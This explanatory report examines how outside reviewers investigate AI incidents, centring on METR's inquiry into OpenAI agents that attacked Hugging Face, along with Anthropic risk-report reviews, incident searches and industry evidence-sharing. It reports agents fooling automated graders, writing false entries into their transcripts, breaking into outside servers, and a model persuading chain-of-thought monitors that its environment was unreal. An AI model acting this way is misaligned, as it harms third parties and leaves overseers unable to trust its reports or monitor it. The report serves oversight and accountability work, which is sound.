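METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. It left out one passage because the team wasn't sure what the agent had meant and worried that a paraphrase would make the meaning look more certain than it was.

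OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, quotes what appears to be the original of at least one passage that METR paraphrased. In it, an agent considers studying some old code changes to help another agent. The original includes the words "But our task doesn't benefit", which METR rendered as "This would not directly benefit my task". The paraphrase keeps the main point but changes "our" to "my", which could matter to a researcher studying whether the agents thought of themselves as a group. OpenAI's decision to publish the passage also suggests that it wasn't especially secret, although the company may have wanted to limit the number of excerpts.

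OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The redactions METR noted include details of how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, which might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did. That question was already outside the investigation's scope.

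### Comparing the accounts

OpenAI and the outside team both published their reports on 26 August. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report in advance and didn't check its claims. The reports agree that impossible tasks helped cause the attack. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The reports also agree that agents often tried to fool automated graders but rarely tried to fool people.

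The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood said the agents could already produce the answer to any task. The transcripts contain evidence of interest in both solutions and the scorer. AI readers analysed 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. They classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though the team didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

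OpenAI's shorter account of the incident is closer to METR's. It explains that worries about the grader led many agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the solutions more securely wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers.

The reports are harder to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI meant attempts to change earlier entries, since METR found no case in which such an attempt succeeded. But anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have had little reason to suspect that the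 transcripts contained false entries.

Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the agents' exact prompt and contains no code or real messages from the board, though OpenAI's shorter account quotes some messages. METR reported some of the missing instructions: the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another method.

Hugging Face's records provide a separate check because OpenAI didn't control them. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, based on the agents' logs on a code sandbox, an isolated computer for running programs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July, about 44% of the total and far more than on any other day. METR found that activity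 on the message board peaked on the same day. Both sets of records show that the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

This agreement makes the timing much more credible, but it provides little evidence about the agents' motives or what happened inside OpenAI. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's transcripts were complete. METR tested their completeness by comparing them with the message board, but OpenAI had supplied both. A stronger test would be to take a random sample of the actions Hugging Face recorded and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

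### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions and kept the power to redact, and it could decline to invite the team back after another incident. Others thought METR should have refused such restrictive terms, or wanted the law to give investigators powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board.

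METR had acknowledged part of this problem in its report. It relies on good relationships with developers and worried that its work might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It admitted that these concerns had affected its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but stood by its conclusions. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, thanked OpenAI and called its cooperation "an excellent precedent".

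METR was probably right to accept the terms. If it had refused, the public might never have learned about the false entries, and would have had much less reason to question OpenAI's account of the motive. But readers can't tell which points METR softened to keep its access. Voluntary access also doesn't help when a developer never invites an outside investigator, so METR's success with OpenAI isn't a good argument against letting regulators require an investigation.

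### The access a full investigation needs

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of cases in which AI agents act against human intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The table compares the access METR called for, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what OpenAI provided.

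| Access METR called for | What the team received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts covering most of the activity from 7 to 13 July, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
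| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the training was out of scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |

Access to the model would let investigators test whether it acted for the reasons it gave and whether it would do something worse under other conditions. Access to the training data would help them find out where the behaviour came from. OpenAI searched its own training records and reported that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one training run that contributed to the internal model. An outside team with the same records could check that result and judge whether OpenAI's planned changes to training would address the cause.

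METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests that a narrower one could give the public and other developers the basic facts sooner.

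## Judging a conclusion when the evidence stays private

METR read about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI but could quote only 30 excerpts, so the public has to take much of its account on trust. METR's regular reviews of Anthropic's risk reports raise the same problem. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe and publishes part of its evidence. METR reads more of the evidence in confidence, and the public receives METR's opinion.

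Shareholders similarly rely on auditors' opinions without seeing a company's invoices. But the law generally requires those audits and sets standards for them, while Anthropic chooses to invite METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing all the evidence: some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both are good reasons to keep a document from the public, but readers still have to decide how much weight to give someone else's opinion of it.

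### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

| Review | What METR saw | What the public saw | What the extra access changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The uncut report, an internal review, test data, written answers and one employee interview | The report with small, marked redactions | Anthropic's report, but not METR's verdict |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The uncut report and answers to questions | The report without five passages | Apparently not the verdict |
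| May 2026: automated research | Extra internal material, some of it from an earlier review | Summaries of internal tests and a staff survey | Little; METR's own tests and public evidence decided the verdict |
| October 2026: misalignment | The internal version of the report | A redacted version | METR's opinion of the monitoring, but not the verdict |
| November 2026: faster AI research | The private report and extensive internal data | METR's main conclusions, without most of the key evidence | Probably a great deal, but readers can't check |

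The first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, several of them about whether training could have taught the model to write misleadingly innocent reasoning. Anthropic answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report to correct the error, which nobody could have found from the published version alone.

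METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, because their accounts might expose a false answer. It had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers, but one interview is weak evidence. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far it had scaled up training between models. These checks work well for finding honest mistakes, but a developer determined to deceive METR could probably have done so.

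In March, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed and suspected there was more. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could see that evidence, but it became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so reviewers who rely on it can't warn anyone before a release.

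METR's May review was the most critical of the first three. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used them. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, but accepted the conclusion anyway because METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

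The May report also shows that counting redactions can mislead, because a report with no blacked-out passages can withhold more than one with five. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask for comment on specific redactions, but the report relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

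By October, METR's agreement rested on narrower grounds. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Readers of the public version would have agreed with METR's conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much. They would also need to know that a conclusion based on limited capabilities stops being valid as models improve.

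Anthropic gave one reviewer, a copy of its model Mythos 5, more access than METR had for that review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave the model its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or omitted anything. After 24 minutes, the model produced a review that called the misalignment section largely faithful. But the review criticised Anthropic for removing every detail of an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An AI model is a questionable judge of its own developer's report about AI models, but this one criticised the company, and readers learned that the incident existed.

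The evidence for November's findings is the hardest to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research could help a rival do the same.

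METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions therefore matter more, because another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR accepted in all five rounds that the risk was low, so anyone who read only the verdicts would have missed most of what it learned.

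### One report on four companies

A reviewer can examine several companies at once and publish a single account of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (May 2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full chain of thought, and supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

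METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think the agents could have made such a deployment hard to shut down. The public received this conclusion about the industry and some of the facts behind it, but METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. That probably made it easier for all four to take part, but it also means a reader can't tell whether one company was doing much worse than the others.

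No company could veto the public report, but each could leave the project silently before approving any facts about itself. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew after reading an unflattering private report. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

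### "We found no others"

A developer that searches its records and reports finding nothing more is also asking the public to trust evidence it can't see. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had identified three incidents, involving six runs, by the day after the search began. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion on its own.

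METR's access to the transcripts improved the record before METR had announced any findings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The incident dated from January, three months before the earliest one Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's search had missed it because the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a whole set of runs that also had internet access.

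With Claude's help, Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". To trust such a statement, a reader needs to know how the developer searched, how often the method misses a real case, and whether anyone rechecked a sample by hand.

The miss rate matters most. If a search misses a share m of all incidents and finds four, the expected number it has missed is roughly

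4 × m / (1 − m)

A 50% miss rate would mean another four missed incidents. A 3% miss rate would mean about 0.1, and "we found no others" would probably be true.

Anthropic's summary of the search doesn't give a miss rate. The second search found all four known incidents, but a search that missed 30% of such cases would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The four were also an easy test, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A developer could estimate its miss rate by planting 100 realistic incidents in the archive without telling the people who run the search. If they found all 100, the miss rate for incidents of that kind would probably be below 3%.

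Some of the planted cases should include a model that insists it is in a simulation. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment wasn't real. Claude did flag that incident in the second search, but another transcript could mislead an AI reader in the same way.

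A random sample would rarely catch incidents this uncommon. A person who read 3,000 of the original 141,006 runs would have had about a 12% chance of finding any of the six reported in July. Network logs would be a better check, because they could show which runs contacted outside servers however an AI reader interpreted the transcripts.

The words "of similar or worse severity" also narrow the claim. Some of the visa applications and the false homicide tip predate Anthropic's September statement, although the company discovered them only later that month. They don't contradict the statement, because they were much milder than breaking into a company, but a reader who remembered it as "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

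Anthropic's August risk report describes a second search of this kind. For 11 months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not worked on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. Afterwards, according to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 checked the contractors' side of about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

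The random sample is a good feature because somebody checked the assumption that the exercises were harmless, but it is small. Even if all 30 were harmless, about 35 of the 378 could still have been misuse. The Next Web also doesn't mention any sample of the exchanges Sonnet 5 didn't flag, which were the vast majority and would show how much it missed.

Anthropic sensibly concluded that other, similar problems had become more likely. It also raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. METR's May review could hardly have caught the omission, since it covered only the section on automated research.

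METR's investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents could answer some of these questions, but METR had listed no report on them by 5 December. Anthropic announced the investigation on 9 September, with an initial term of eight weeks. The two organisations may have extended it, as their agreement allows, or METR may have finished without yet publishing. Until METR reports, Anthropic's account of these incidents remains that of an interested party, although anyone can check its reading of the published Mythos 5 transcript.

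### A checklist for claims about private evidence

| Ask about | A reassuring answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claim names the systems, dates and kinds of event it covers | It reports "no similar incidents" without defining "similar" |
| Selection | The reviewer chose records from a complete list | The developer chose them |
| Access | The reviewer could question staff, follow up on answers and run the model | The reviewer read only a finished report |
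| Redaction | The reviewer states whether its conclusions depend on the missing parts | Nobody outside the developer knows what is missing |
| Payment | The reviewer lists everything it received, including free computing | It states only that it took no money |
| Veto | The developer could remove secrets but not block publication | The developer could block the review or withdraw unnoticed |

A veto can make even a favourable review less informative. Suppose a developer's reassuring conclusion has a 10% chance of being wrong. A reviewer endorses every correct conclusion, but also half of the wrong ones because it sees only part of the evidence. One endorsement then lowers the chance that the conclusion is wrong to about 5%.

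Now suppose the developer can quietly commission three reviews and block any it dislikes. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, a wrong conclusion will get at least one endorsement 87.5% of the time, so a published endorsement lowers the chance that the conclusion is wrong only from 10% to about 9%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but announcing every review before it begins would rule out the practice. Anthropic announced METR's investigation in September, so the public at least knows that a report is due.

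The checklist also applies to reviewers' claims about themselves. In August METR (2026) stated that it had done an "initial scan" of its own tests and had no evidence that any agents had hacked third parties during them. The scope is fairly clear, but METR did not say how it had searched or how many runs it had covered. Until METR publishes the more detailed update it promised, its statement deserves no more confidence than a similar one from a developer.

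### Can a reviewer that needs access be independent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every leading AI company should give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, but METR would be at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges also notes that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that by its own account some of its staff have strong social ties to them.

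METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it accepts free use of their models, which the companies otherwise sell. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR grew, and a programme at the RAND Corporation that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. A link that is easier to document is that Holden Karnofsky, who once led Coefficient Giving, co-wrote the first Anthropic report that METR reviewed.

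METR has some answers to this. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could probably survive losing any one company's free computing. It has also criticised Anthropic in public, most clearly in May and November, and it discloses its compromises. In its four-company report, METR wrote that it stood by its conclusions but had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. It had also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

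METR's main difficulty is that it needs access, which a company can end, and more money doesn't solve that. Anthropic's new arrangement reduces the problem somewhat. In October the company gave six METR employees equipment, office space and use of its internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access is almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and that the company can't veto their published risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may disclose when Anthropic has required redactions and whether its findings depend on the redacted material, as it did in November.

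Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which should help with the staff shortage. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, but both decisions are still Anthropic's own. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of a risk report but had not done so by August.

Gyges is right that none of this amounts to regulation, and Amodei's comparison with banking suggests more authority than METR has. But that doesn't mean METR can't be a meaningful check. Its follow-up question led to a correction to Anthropic's 2025 report, and preparations for its investigation uncovered an incident that Anthropic had missed. A legal right of access would let a reviewer keep asking such questions even when the company no longer wanted to answer them.

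### Analysing records without taking them away

Some of these conflicts would ease if an outsider could analyse a developer's records without receiving a copy. Researchers who need confidential US census data already do this in secure centres, where staff check their results before anything leaves. Hardware can enforce a similar rule by isolating a program from the rest of the computer and from the company that owns the computer.

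For incident records, the process could work as follows.

1. The developer encrypts its transcripts and publishes a hash of them, so that it can't swap them later.
2. The investigator encrypts a search program, so that the developer can't see what it is looking for.
3. Both sides agree on what may leave the machine, such as counts and up to 20 short excerpts, and on a filter that blocks everything else.
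4. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. This is called attestation. Each side checks the signature and releases its decryption key only if the machine is running the agreed filter.
5. The search runs, and only the permitted results leave.

Google and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, tried a related method on model testing in August. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google never saw, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Hardware attestation protected each side's secrets, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google received a confidential report, but neither side published a safety score, so the public learned nothing new about Gemini's safety. Parts of the process still required trust in Google.

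For incidents, this method would suit narrow questions, such as how many of 481 million transcripts contain a particular victim's address. The developer couldn't tailor its answer because it wouldn't know the question. The method would suit open-ended investigation less well. METR realised that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name only after reading widely in a larger set of transcripts, and an investigator who had to agree on every kind of output in advance might never have followed up such a clue.

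Like a hash, attestation can't show that the developer supplied every transcript, so an investigator would still need an outside record, such as Hugging Face's server logs. If Hugging Face loaded those logs into the same machine, a program could match them against OpenAI's transcripts without either company reading the other's files. However, researchers have repeatedly found flaws in chips designed to provide this kind of isolation.

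## Exchanging incident evidence between competing developers

A competing developer cares less than a regulator about who was at fault and mainly wants to know whether its own agents would do the same thing. After the Hugging Face attack, a regulator had good reason to ask who at OpenAI had seen the warning of 27 June and why the tests continued. Google or Meta would have had more use for the conditions that triggered the agents' behavior: thousands of agents working at once, impossible tasks, a software service they could write to, and the belief that a scorer would check their methods. With those details, engineers could recreate the conditions and test their own models.

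They would also need to know how often the behaviour occurred. In the earlier example of pooled sessions, an agent opens a live website in 1.6% of runs in which its practice page times out. Another developer whose model behaved identically would have only a 28% chance of seeing this in 20 such runs, and would need 186 for a 95% chance. If the developer did not know about the time-out and tested with a working page, where the behaviour occurs once in 16,500 runs, it would need nearly 50,000 runs for the same 95% chance. A short message that gives the trigger and the rate could therefore be more useful to a competitor than a long transcript that omits them.

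### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange this kind of technical information. It is voluntary and, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out, covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data.
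- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, and "model autonomy".

Little is public about how members have used the agreement. The Forum arranged early briefings for researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's threat reports. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test datasets of biology and hacking prompts that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. It reported that the exchange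 had helped members improve their safety and security, but gave no example of a specific fix and no figures for each company's contributions.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief listed nine permitted uses for shared information, including model evaluations, monitoring and planning for incidents. The Forum also warned that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is fair for early warnings, but it is a poor reason to exempt an event that the law already requires a developer to report.

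None of the three categories mentions an agent that breaks its own operator's limits. The examples of vulnerabilities and threats involve people attacking a model, but a control incident can happen without an attack. A developer could still argue that such an agent has a flaw affecting its "intended functionality", or that the event demonstrates model autonomy. Members are therefore probably allowed to share control incidents under the agreement, but not clearly encouraged to. The gap is awkward because the Forum wants voluntary sharing to handle most near misses. Adding control incidents as a fourth category would close it.

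The agreement also excludes everyone outside the six companies. SpaceXAI isn't a member, and neither is Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. The Frontier Model Forum plans to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists no update after May 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchanged evidence about the summer's incidents.

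### What cyber-security sharing centres exchange

Banks, hospitals and power companies have long exchanged information about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, which usually serve one industry each. Members can send technical indicators separately from finished analysis. An indicator is a fact that a computer can check, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file. If an address arrives in a standard format such as STIX, the recipient's software can start blocking it within minutes. An analyst's account of who attacked and why can follow weeks later.

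The sender can attach a label that limits further sharing. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels, red information is only for the individual recipients. Recipients can share amber information with people who need it in their own organisation and its clients, though a stricter version of amber excludes the clients. They can share green information within the wider security community, and anyone may publish information marked clear.

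These labels control who may read something, while the Forum's permitted uses control what the reader may do with it. AI developers need both kinds of rule, because an engineer at a rival company could obey a red label and still use a transcript to improve a commercial product.

Some AI indicators would work much like those in cyber-security. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests developers share "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The aim is to catch distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. But these indicators mostly identify outsiders who misuse a model, so they wouldn't reveal much about a developer's own agent. A hashed prompt also matches only if another user sends exactly the same text.

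An indicator of agent misbehaviour would have to describe a situation that a recipient can recreate. It could take at least three forms, which the table illustrates with the practice page.

| Form | Illustration | What the recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour description | "When a practice site fails, the agent may look for the real one." | Search its own transcripts and design a test | It may design the wrong test and find nothing |
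| Prompt and environment | The agent's instructions and tools, with a copy of the practice site set to time out | Recreate the original conditions with its own model | The files may reveal internal tools, and the recipient must decide what counts as a failure |
| Reproducible test case | The same material, plus a scoring rule ("fails if the agent contacts any other site") and the observed rate of 1.6% | Run the test hundreds of times and compare rates | It takes the most work to build and loses value if it leaks |

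A developer could send the description on the day it discovers the problem and the test case once it has confirmed the trigger. The test case should simulate the live site, so that another company's agent can't repeat the incident during the test.

### Testing each other's models

Developers can also produce evidence about a competitor's models without asking for its records. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

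OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions:** The Claude models were the best at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3.
- **Jailbreaks:** The Claude models resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, though, they performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
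- **False statements:** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up.
- **Scheming:** o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

Anthropic tested for problems such as sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help users do harm.

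The exercise gave each company evidence that the other hadn't selected. OpenAI had its own transcripts of Claude, including its reasoning, and published excerpts from them. In one excerpt, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password, decided not to reveal it, and then revealed it while explaining that the attacker's message didn't match it. A summary saying that the model recognised the attack would have been true but badly misleading, because it would have left out that the model gave the password away.

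But a test that one company develops can be too easy for another's models. In the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed to Claude the messages from conversations that people had found by searching for ways to lead particular OpenAI models astray. It warned that the Claude models might have other weaknesses that these conversations didn't test. Similarly, a competitor learns something important if its model fails a test case from an incident, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

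Rivals can also test only public models this way, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of OpenAI's unreleased model. A new test also can't establish what an agent did in July. Cross-testing is a good way to find shared weaknesses, but developers still have to supply the evidence from their own incidents.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at Thinking Machines Lab later extended such comparisons to more companies, generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. This is another reason not to assume that a competitor's failure, or the fix for it, will carry over to one's own model.

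### Competition law

Companies often cite competition law as an obstacle to sharing. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition, and exchanging some kinds of information, such as future prices, can be evidence of such an agreement. A test case for a misbehaving agent contains no information of that kind. Just Security accepts that current law presumably allows some sharing about AI security risks, but argues that uncertainty makes company lawyers cautious. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

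The law on collaboration between competitors became less clear after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice scrapped their 2000 guidelines on the subject in late 2024. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow for an incident.

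Antitrust law raised the same problem for cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies stated that antitrust law shouldn't be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Their statement didn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, and in 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption. It covers traditional cyber threats, so it might apply to the address of a server that attacked Hugging Face, but probably not to a test of why an agent ignores its instructions. ArcaMax reported in June that political objections had held up the exemption's long-term renewal.

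On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties introduced a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about listed risks, among them AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down, including through unauthorised or deceptive activity. That description fits the Hugging Face agents much better than the Forum's categories do, but it might not cover a milder event, such as a single visa form sent to the wrong website.

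Under the bill, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted for an exclusively protective purpose, and a recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses. The exemption would not cover exchanges of price or cost information. These conditions are sensible, although the exclusive-purpose requirement could cause problems when the same repair makes an agent both safer and more useful to customers.

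The bill's second exemption is much more controversial. It would let companies agree to delay developing or releasing AI if they first notified the Department of Justice. Customers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most experts on its panel opposed a formal exemption for coordinated slowdowns but thought guidance from the agencies would help.

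These objections concern agreements to slow down and apply little to exchanging incident evidence. A company that learns how a rival's agent escaped can still release its own model the next day. Congress could pass the first exemption without the second. The agencies could act sooner by stating that exchanging test cases and technical details of safety failures is normally lawful. This guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, but cautious lawyers could rely on it.

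It is hard to know how much sharing would follow. The Just Security article, written by people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill, acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A company that wants to keep an embarrassing incident private also has a reason to blame the law.

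### Free-riding, imitation and leaks

Even with full legal protection, a developer might prefer to receive evidence without providing any. Suppose a test case costs $60,000 to build and saves each of the Forum's six members $25,000. Together they save $150,000, but the company that builds it loses $35,000. The Forum could split the cost by paying its own staff to turn members' incident records into tests. It could also make access depend on contributions, though a simple quota would encourage companies to submit trivial cases.

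Competitors might also train their models on each other's transcripts. A few excerpts would help little, but the 1,300 transcripts METR studied probably contain billions of tokens. The Forum's rules limit members to safety-related uses, but a developer would struggle to prove that a rival had broken them. A test case largely avoids this problem because it needs only the instructions and environment, not the original model's output.

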